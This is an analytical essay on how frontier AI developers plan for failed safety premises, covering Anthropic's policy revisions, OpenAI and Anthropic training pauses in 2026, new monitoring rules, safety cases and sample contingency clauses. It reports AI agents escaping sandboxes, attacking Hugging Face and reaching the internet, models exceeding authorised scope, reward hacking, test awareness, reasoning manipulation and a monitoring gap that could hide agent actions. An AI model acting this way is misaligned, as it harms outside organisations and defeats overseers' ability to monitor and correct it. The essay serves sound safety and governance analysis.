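From 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic had a stronger fallback outside its agenda. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a capability-threshold framework, committed it to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic would delay if a model became dangerously capable before the safeguards were ready.

Such a pledge covers the failure of several premises at once. Safeguards might have been late because AI was a poor safety researcher, because capabilities had jumped, or because a new paradigm had made the old safeguards useless. Anthropic would not have needed to know which had happened, since the trigger was the gap between capabilities and safeguards. It would still have needed tests that detected the capability in time, so the pledge offered little protection if the tests failed to do so.

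Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and made the pledge conditional. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to carry out regardless of other companies from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better.

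Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It had not yet faced this situation but thought it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes a second argument in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

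The second argument is more persuasive, because a pledge that discourages honest measurement damages the evidence that should trigger it. But Anthropic could have reduced this problem in other ways, for instance by letting an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. The first argument may be right if others refuse to stop, but it also means that the fallback disappears when competition is most intense.

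Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was committed to pause even if its competitors did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A reader replied that this understated the matter. He argued that the old text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that the company could have made the promise conditional on its competitors if it had meant to. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, although he credits it for announcing the change before it had to choose whether to pause.

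By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who appoint part of its board, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the split between company plans and industry recommendations, as well as the commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations. Even without that cooperation, Anthropic might have to pause if it were clearly ahead, because the exception that The Indian Express described applies only when a competitor has already released a comparable model.

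Version 3.4 also contains the most precise trigger in any of these documents. Anthropic will treat AI as having dramatically accelerated AI research if it sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Twice the normal rate would mean two such years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth. On Epoch AI's index, which Anthropic does not mention, this would be roughly 28 points a year instead of the recent 14.

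Crossing this threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and submit its risk reports to outside review. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer at this level should make a strong argument that its users, staff and AI systems are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz points out that if keeping the risk low requires the stricter measures, Anthropic's own weaker plan presumably does not keep it low.

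The trigger also does not cover most failures of the four premises. It concerns acceleration, a precautionary premise that the agendas already prepare for. If human researchers found a new paradigm that doubled the rate of progress, Anthropic could meet the first half of the test but not the second, because automation would not have caused the doubling. The same would be true of a sudden jump from an unusually successful training run.

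### Whether replanning is the contingency plan

The developers could object to this exercise on the grounds that nobody can write detailed instructions for a paradigm that no one has invented. On this view, the best protection is to have measures ready to apply at short notice and to revise the plan regularly. Albanie thought it very likely that Google DeepMind would replan well before its assumptions expired. Anthropic put the idea more strongly in 2023, when it wrote that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". OpenAI built revision into its Preparedness Framework to avoid preserving obsolete safety methods.

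There is evidence that the developers mean what they say about revising their plans. OpenAI abandoned its belief in a sudden AGI moment, and Google DeepMind's safety team changed its mind about the value of working on present-day models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows goals being added and removed within months. In October 2026, for example, the company completed and removed a goal it had set in February, with a target date of January 2027, to match all the participants in its public bug bounty at finding ways around its safeguards. A detailed contingency plan from 2023 would probably have been out of date by then.

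A paradigm shift is the hardest test of this defence. Suppose a small company finds a method of building AI that draws little on today's models, and within a few months its systems match the best of today's. Shah and colleagues made Google DeepMind's anytime approach quick to apply by choosing measures that fit easily into the current way of developing models. The new method has a different development process, so Google DeepMind could no longer count on applying those measures quickly.

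Restricted access, isolated test environments and records of what the system does would help with almost any kind of AI, and vetting users would still make sense. Amplified oversight might work if the new systems learned from feedback. Reading a model's reasoning would be useless if the model did not reason in words, and interpretability researchers might have to start again. Google DeepMind could immediately apply the measures that still worked, but it would have lost much of what it relies on to train an aligned system.

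A developer whose premise fails would have to replan. Suppose it reviews its plan once a year and needs six months to write and test a new one. If the premise fails at a random moment, the developer waits an average of six months for the next review, so it typically goes a year without a suitable plan. In the worst case it goes 18 months.

A breakthrough is more dangerous if it looks like a curiosity at first, as it might in Byrnes's scenario of a breakthrough by a small team. A company would respond to a rival's spectacular announcement without waiting for a scheduled review, but here somebody would have to argue, from a few odd results elsewhere, for dropping a plan that hundreds of colleagues were working on. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff who saw a real alert let the test continue because no rule required them to stop it. A team that has promised only to replan when necessary likewise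 has no rule requiring it to change course.

So the defence holds for slow changes and for the details of a response. It does not justify omitting what evidence would prompt a decision or what that decision would be, because a developer can specify both without knowing what the new paradigm will be. For example, it could commit to a review within two weeks if any system outside the current paradigm matched a leading model on a chosen set of tests, and name the person who must call that review. Anthropic has defined this kind of trigger in its threshold for accelerated research, and OpenAI already records the conditions that would undermine its judgment about a model.

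Replanning also requires someone to pause development while the new plan is made. If Google DeepMind had discovered the new method itself, it could delay further training until it had suitable safeguards. If a rival had discovered it, the rival would control the pace of development. Anthropic's reason for changing its pledge applies directly to this case, since a competitor would already have a comparable model and Anthropic would no longer be bound to stop. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and on 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a reader of its policy could not have known in advance whether it would.

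## Comparing the written plans with what developers did in 2026

None of the four premises failed outright in 2026, but events cast enough doubt on the one about early warning that OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work. Their decisions are a good test of whether developers can replan when they need to. The last column of the table shows whether a rule the company had already published called for each decision.

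| Decision | Trigger | How long it lasted | Published rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut off access to an internal model built for long tasks (reported 20 July) | Misbehaviour during internal use | Until it had new tests and monitoring | None cited |
| OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements (7 August) | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Varied by task | Yes |
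| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | Two weeks | Partly |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | Until 28 August | Partly |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models (20 September) | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days | None cited |
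| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Internal safety tests | No end date given | Unclear |
| Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models (summer) | Breaches during such tests | Over by 31 August | None cited |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments (summer) | Breaches during cyber tests | Several weeks, longer for some | None cited |

### What each company stopped

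The first pause in the table was small. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI cut off access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. It took the episode as support for iterative deployment, which is reasonable because a few internal users found the problem before a wider release. But OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

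The attack led to much larger pauses. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided task by task whether work could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to attack their own research environments and find weaknesses.

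OpenAI says it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had got into real systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments and used the time to build a monitor for them.

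Anthropic suspects that faults in its training environments contributed to the breaches, because a model that can earn rewards by cheating may learn to misbehave elsewhere. It tested this by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' infrastructure. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment concentrated many faulty environments in one training run, so it exaggerates the effect of ordinary training. Even so, the result is a good reason to check training environments after an incident in testing.

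Outsiders could not follow these decisions as they happened. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic did not reveal until 31 August that it had paused some training environments for several weeks, probably including the week of that statement. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that neither company had stopped everything, but considers Anthropic's training pause the more important and probably the more expensive of the company's two pauses.

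Google DeepMind is harder to assess. Press comparisons such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) cover OpenAI and Anthropic and mention no similar pause at Google DeepMind. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because Anthropic's pause became public late. The Google DeepMind safety team's clearest public revision in 2026 came in July, when it published its new view that present-day models are worth studying. The team did not present this change as a response to an incident.

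### Whether a written rule called for the pauses

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

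This is the best example in 2026 of a published threshold working as intended. A test result triggered OpenAI's response, so no outsider had to suffer a breach from Astra first. OpenAI also acted before it was certain of the Critical rating, which it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them to run commands on the computer running it.

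The framework was much less help with the Hugging Face attack. It ties safeguards mainly to what a model can do, but the attack also exposed a lack of supervision. OpenAI had been monitoring the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers released models, and extends to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

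OpenAI conceded in August that it needed to go beyond the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considers the original version, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Yet Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop unsafe development "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". This is accurate for Astra, but it overstates the framework's role in other cases.

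Anthropic had committed to even less in writing. In February it had made its pledge to pause conditional, and GovAI notes that the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments". Its summer pauses were therefore voluntary, and a reader of its published policy could not have predicted them.

### How the pauses ended

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Part of its evidence that models had improved came from a test based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the original cyber test and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, though Astra's result may be partly due to its awareness of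 being tested.

Twenty-three days after the restart, another model gained limited access to the internet. This was a research model in training, and it used a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI had already begun isolating its risky workloads in August so that one compromised component would not be enough to get a model online, but those repairs had evidently left a gap.

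OpenAI noticed the September breach much sooner than the July attack, when it took nine days to discover what its agents were doing. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran the records of the July attack through the new monitors, which would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the monitors knowing what had happened in July, so the September result is better evidence that they work.

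OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It may also have stopped because of reports that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. During the pause, OpenAI ordered teams of agents to try to escape their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and used them to get out, move between systems and reach the internet.

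OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors detecting it. This limited claim leaves open whether a more determined agent could find a difficult route.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier, so nobody outside could have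 objected before it restarted.

Anthropic's pauses ended more gradually. By 31 August it had resumed its cyber tests, with a monitor that can block an escape attempt before the model carries it out. Most reinforcement learning had also restarted, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or a better monitor.

### What replaced the old rules

OpenAI's most useful new rule sets a deadline for responding to an alert. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic. In June, OpenAI's staff had investigated a real alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause the test unless they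 had a good reason to continue.

By November, OpenAI also had a central control that could halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, even if a project had not built its own off switch. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between tasks. The new system also relies heavily on AI. Automated investigators examine suspicious runs, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Repairing its early-warning system has therefore made the company more dependent on the premise that it can trust AI to help with safety.

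OpenAI went further on 28 September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that AI developers will struggle to make theirs as rigorous because new and complicated behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

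The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what the documentation should cover. Developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training may not proceed. They would keep the model's written reasoning hidden from the automated graders that reward it, so that monitors can still rely on it. They would also keep unalterable records of what agents did.

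Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This is an advance, because none of the contingency clauses in the developers' main agendas names a decision-maker. The proposal also resembles Albanie's view that progress would have to stop without a strong enough safety case.

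However, every manager on that list works for the company whose training run would stop. OpenAI presented these as early guidelines, and they cover only training by reinforcement learning. A safety case for one run also doesn't cover what the company should do if a premise behind its whole agenda fails. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it had said little more about outside checks on them. It said only that the board's safety committee "may" oversee its decisions about whether protections are sufficient.

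### The premises that company leaders questioned

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) is the frankest account of how OpenAI's thinking had changed. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the essay on 6 September, three days after Astra's release. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that this would not be enough and "broader interventions are required".

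He keeps the premise about the paradigm. He thinks AI becomes more intelligent mainly because developers train it with more computation, and that they discover new algorithms largely along the way. He expects this to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

He expects the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023, and says that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise it. This weakens the premise of continuity as OpenAI had used it, because OpenAI had relied on having time to learn from each release, and larger jumps would leave more to learn at once. It does not contradict Google DeepMind's version, because it is compatible with smooth progress relative to inputs.

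Pachocki's account weakens the premise about early warning most. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their chains of thought, and Pachocki says it can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes that researchers can combine chain-of-thought monitoring with tools that inspect a model's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to become a limit on AI progress.

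Pachocki also doubts that alignment will keep far enough ahead of general ability, but he still counts on AI to help. He thinks that without more powerful AI, researchers are unlikely to soon develop a good theory of how models generalise, and OpenAI's first priority remains an automated researcher that can work on alignment. Fortune (2026) discusses the essay alongside OpenAI's own report on automated research, in which more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI would therefore be relying on help that isn't yet fully available, while its chief scientist thinks no developer can responsibly scale "at maximum speed for much longer".

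Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". ANI (2026) reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

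Amodei's essay mainly weakens the premise that safety research will keep pace, because developers who expected that would not need to coordinate a slowdown. It does not weaken Anthropic's argument from February that if one company paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. In 2023, Anthropic planned to urge a halt in AI progress if alignment proved extremely hard. In 2026, it asked for something milder and did not say which of its three scenarios it now thought it was in.

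The proposal also depends on governments acting quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei earlier compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow, two of his three steps may come too late.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improve. They argued that OpenAI and others could lose control even of a fully aligned system if people could no longer understand what it was doing. If so, alignment alone would not be enough, which weakens OpenAI's belief that greater intelligence will help to make superintelligence safe. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would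 depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, the ability Pachocki had said was declining.

OpenAI suggests setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and if it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Pachocki acknowledges that developers can't easily compare these scores with each other, and that the scores don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning lifted o1 far above the trend in 2024, so a limit based on perplexity alone could have missed the largest general surprise in Epoch AI's index.

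This is close to a contingency clause for when early warning fails. It states the premise, some of the evidence and the change, which is to stop building more capable systems until the safeguards are ready. But it doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down together. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The record partly supports him, since OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused without an agreement. Pachocki gives a stronger reason to keep going, that defenders need very capable AI to secure computer systems before attackers can exploit them. He takes this argument seriously but warns against using it as "an excuse for recklessness".

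### Whether the pauses show that developers can adapt

When OpenAI's agents attacked another company, OpenAI had no published plan for how to respond. It still stopped risky work once it discovered the attack, published a rule with a 30-minute limit within six weeks of the attack, and proposed a way to decide on training runs about six weeks after that. This supports the developers' claim that they can replan without writing everything down in advance.

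Anthropic's record before the summer supports it too, because the company made several changes without being forced to by harm to anyone outside it. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

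OpenAI took its broadest measures only after a real company had been attacked. Its staff had seen related warnings in May, June and early July, but none of them led to a pause on this scale. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own breaches because OpenAI had disclosed a breach. Until then, Anthropic had mostly checked samples of its test records after the tests had run, and it admits that it overlooked tests run by outside evaluators.

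Both companies acted early on problems they were already measuring, if someone had to act on the results. OpenAI was testing Astra for dangerous cyber abilities, and Anthropic was looking for reward hacking. They acted late where nobody was watching closely, or where staff could dismiss an alarm. Even in Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed faults that the automated monitors had found. Improvising worked once people had recognised a problem but did little to help them notice it in the first place.

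The pauses were also short. Two weeks is enough time to repair a sandbox, but probably not to replace an alignment method that has stopped working. Anthropic later decided to delay pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it said had nothing to do with any incident. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. It accepted that disadvantage for 11 days, but a new paradigm or a failed alignment method might require a pause of many months. Neither company has yet had to hold back for that long while a rival continued.

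## Writing a contingency plan for a failed premise

A failed premise might force a developer to stop work for many months, so the developer should agree on the first steps beforehand. A usable contingency clause should specify the premise, a signpost with a threshold, an action, who decides, how long the action takes and what evidence would reverse it. The developers' own clauses leave out the last two. If stopping takes three weeks, the signpost has to give at least three weeks' notice. If nobody has agreed when work may resume, managers will be reluctant to stop, and the most impatient of them may end the pause too soon.

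Here is a short specimen for each of the four premises. They are illustrative, with made-up numbers.

- **The current paradigm continues.** If a system built outside the current paradigm comes within five points of the company's best model on three of five chosen tests, the chief scientist halts the company's own work on the new method within two days. Work resumes when the safety team has tried every safeguard on a small system of the new kind and replaced those that failed.
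- **General capability makes no large jumps.** If a model in training scores more than 20 points above its forecast on three of ten broad tests, the head of testing pauses the run within 24 hours. It resumes when the safeguards have passed tests against a model at the higher level.
- **Signs of danger appear early enough.** Every three months, outside testers secretly plant ten violations in the company's training runs. If staff miss more than two for over a day, the head of security cuts off all agents' access to outside tools within an hour. Access returns after staff catch at least nine out of ten in a new drill.
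- **AI helps enough for safety research to keep pace.** If the next model is likely to arrive before its safeguards, the head of safety delays it. This takes three weeks to arrange, and the delay ends when the safety team can work faster.

The clause on early warning uses a drill because a company that misses warning signs could also miss a sign that it is doing so.

### A trigger worked out in full

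The clause about AI help shows how to choose a threshold. Suppose a safety team needs 60 days to build and test safeguards for the next model, and can't start until it has the current model to work with. New models arrive 90 days apart at first, and each interval is 20% shorter than the last.

| Interval | Length in days | Ends on day | Days to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Second | 72 | 162 | 12 |
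| Third | 57.6 | 219.6 | −2.4 |
| Fourth | 46.1 | 265.7 | −13.9 |

In the third interval, the safeguards would be ready about two days too late. The company could hold back the finished model until then, but the model would still be on its own computers without adequate protection. Even an unreleased model can do damage, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

The company should therefore decide before it begins to train that model. If each training run starts when the previous model is ready, the deadline is day 162, at the end of the second interval. If the company needs three weeks to reschedule its computers and warn its customers, it has to decide by day 141.

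The signpost has to be a forecast, which the company can base on its own training schedule, because short intervals would show up in its records too late. By day 141, it has completed only one interval, which lasted 90 days. A rule triggered by a completed interval shorter than 60 days would take effect on day 220, after the underprotected model had arrived.

The forecast may be wrong. If a model could arrive 10% sooner than forecast, the threshold has to be 60 / 0.9, or about 67 days, so that the team still gets its 60 days. The second interval is long enough at 72 days, so the deadline is still day 141. But if the model could arrive 20% sooner, the threshold rises to 60 / 0.8, or 75 days. The second interval is then too short, and the deadline moves 72 days earlier to day 69, three weeks before that interval starts.

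Two smaller errors together can have the same effect. If a model could arrive 10% early and its safeguards could take 10% longer than planned, the threshold is 66 / 0.9, or just over 73 days, which also rules out the second interval.

An earlier trigger will cause more false alarms, but these need not be expensive. The company could keep training models and simply leave at least 75 days between them. That would lengthen the second interval by only three days and the third by about 17. With a 20% margin for error, the full clause might be:

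- **Premise:** AI speeds up safety research enough for each model's safeguards to be ready before the model is.
- **Signpost:** the company forecasts that the next interval will last less than 75 days.
- **Action:** it leaves at least 75 days between models.
- **Decision:** the head of safety decides, or a named deputy if the head is away. Only the board's safety committee can overrule them.
- **Time:** three weeks. Staff update the forecast every two weeks and could notice a change up to two weeks late, so they forecast each interval at least five weeks before it starts.
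- **Reversal:** when two sets of safeguards in a row have passed outside tests in less than 60 days, the company divides the longer of the two times by 0.8 to get the new minimum. If they took 44 and 48 days, the minimum would fall to 60 days.

The example assumes that safeguards take 60 days however capable the models become. If each new model cut that time by a fifth, the team would always finish the safeguards on time, with 30, 24 and then 19 days to spare in the first three intervals. If each model cut it by only a tenth, the team would first miss its deadline in the fifth interval.

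### How other industries keep such rules in use

Somebody has to keep checking the signpost after the people who wrote the clause have moved on. Industries with dangerous equipment do this partly through safety cases, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

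Feakins and colleagues describe a process for managing hazards, such as a model that can help someone make a chemical weapon. Each hazard goes into a log, and a linked tracking system assigns someone to reduce it. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The process doesn't cover failed premises, but a developer could log its premises in the same way, with an owner for each one and a list of the safety claims that depend on it. If a premise failed, its owner would know which claims to withdraw until someone rechecked them.

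Engineers can make those links easy to follow by drawing the safety case as a diagram that leads from the main claim down to the evidence. In 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in one notation for such diagrams.

Feakins and colleagues criticise existing safety cases for frontier AI because these mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They want managers to consider the risks of a new architecture before anyone develops it, such as one that performs better but makes a model's reasoning harder to read. A developer that followed this advice would check its premise about readable reasoning before building a looped transformer like the one in Astra.

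A safety case can also become "paper safety", the field's term for a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company was going to do. Logging premises would not prevent this, because much would still depend on the risk owner's judgment. British regulation allows an owner to stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In a race with other developers, almost any delay could look disproportionate to a risk owner whose employer would bear the cost.

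### Choosing a fallback

A clause also needs an action that would still work after the premise had failed. The main options have different requirements:

| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or halt | Control over training and, for a long halt, cooperation from rivals | A rival continues |
| Restrict deployment | Vetted users, monitoring and secure weights | The danger comes from training or internal use |
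| Spend more on safety research | Skilled people, computing power and results that people can check | Time runs out, or nobody can judge the results |
| Study safety without relying on the current paradigm | Years of steady funding | A new paradigm arrives before the research is ready |

If AI capabilities jump, slowing down is the best first step because a developer can do it alone and it gives the other measures time to work. Restricting deployment is less disruptive and is often enough when the main danger is that users will misuse a model.

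More money for safety research helps least in an emergency, because a team can't hire and train people in a few weeks. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* therefore advises an imaginary responsible developer to spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI has made AI research meaningfully faster, perhaps more than three times as fast. This preparation includes strengthening security and getting ready to have AI do safety research. But the paper also advises the developer to increase its AI's capabilities aggressively during this period, which makes sense only if the developer can slow down later, when competition may be fiercer.

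Research that doesn't rely on the current paradigm has to start earliest. In the terms of assumption-based planning, it is a hedging action, and a developer that began it only after a new paradigm had appeared would probably be too late. Google DeepMind names three long-term fields:

- Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.
- The science of deep learning tries to explain why training produces the models it does.
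- Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification.

Some of these research areas would be more useful than others after a paradigm shift. Agent foundations depends least on how developers build AI. The science of deep learning would still apply if the new systems were neural networks, but much of it would be useless otherwise. Feakins and colleagues expect the complexity of general-purpose neural networks to make formal methods hard to apply, since people already question how practical these methods are for simpler software. Formal methods might work better if the new systems were easier to analyse, but developers can't count on that.

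A developer should avoid choosing fallbacks that all depend on the same condition. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions behind Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda and claims that the whole plan fails if any one of them does. That is too strong in general, because some premises can fail without much harm, but the essay sensibly recommends several actions that rely on different conditions. If two fallbacks each have a 60% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 84%. If both work only when rivals cooperate, that chance may still be 60%.

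### What existing proposals depend on

Researchers outside the three developers have written more detailed plans, and each swaps some of the developers' premises for others.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asks what a company should do if it expects to build AGI by 2027 and will not accept a delay of more than three months. His two minimum goals are that nobody can steal the company's most capable model and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not scheming successfully.

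Hobbhahn's plan includes a contingency. As long as a model's written reasoning is readable and accurately reflects why it acts, the developer relies mainly on monitoring. Otherwise, the developer relies mainly on control, which means assuming that the model is scheming and limiting the harm it could do. In both cases, the other approach serves as a backup. Hobbhahn would have developers pay up to twice as much to run a model with readable reasoning, or five times as much when the stakes are high, to avoid having to rely mainly on control.

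The branch has no numerical threshold, but Hobbhahn also wants a company's leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for it. Doing both would supply much of what the developers' clauses lack.

His plan is weaker on the other premises. It assumes that AI will not undergo a major paradigm change, and it gives fundamental research low priority because the results may come too late. That is reasonable if AGI is two years away, but it leaves the company with few alternatives if the assumption is wrong. Three months is also a short delay. In the worked example, leaving 75 days between models would add 87 days of delay by the end of the fifth interval, so the company would exceed its three-month limit during the sixth. Hobbhahn admits that a company unwilling to wait longer might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning.

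*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for different levels of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it little support. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

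Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show why a fallback should specify how much time and support it needs. A company that wrote its contingency plan for Plan B but had only the time and support assumed in Plan D would have the wrong plan, even if it had predicted the technology perfectly.

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since written a rough roadmap for Plan C. According to the *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the leading company should normally pause once its AI can automate both AI research and continuing safety work. The company should then use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy, and let it manage further progress.

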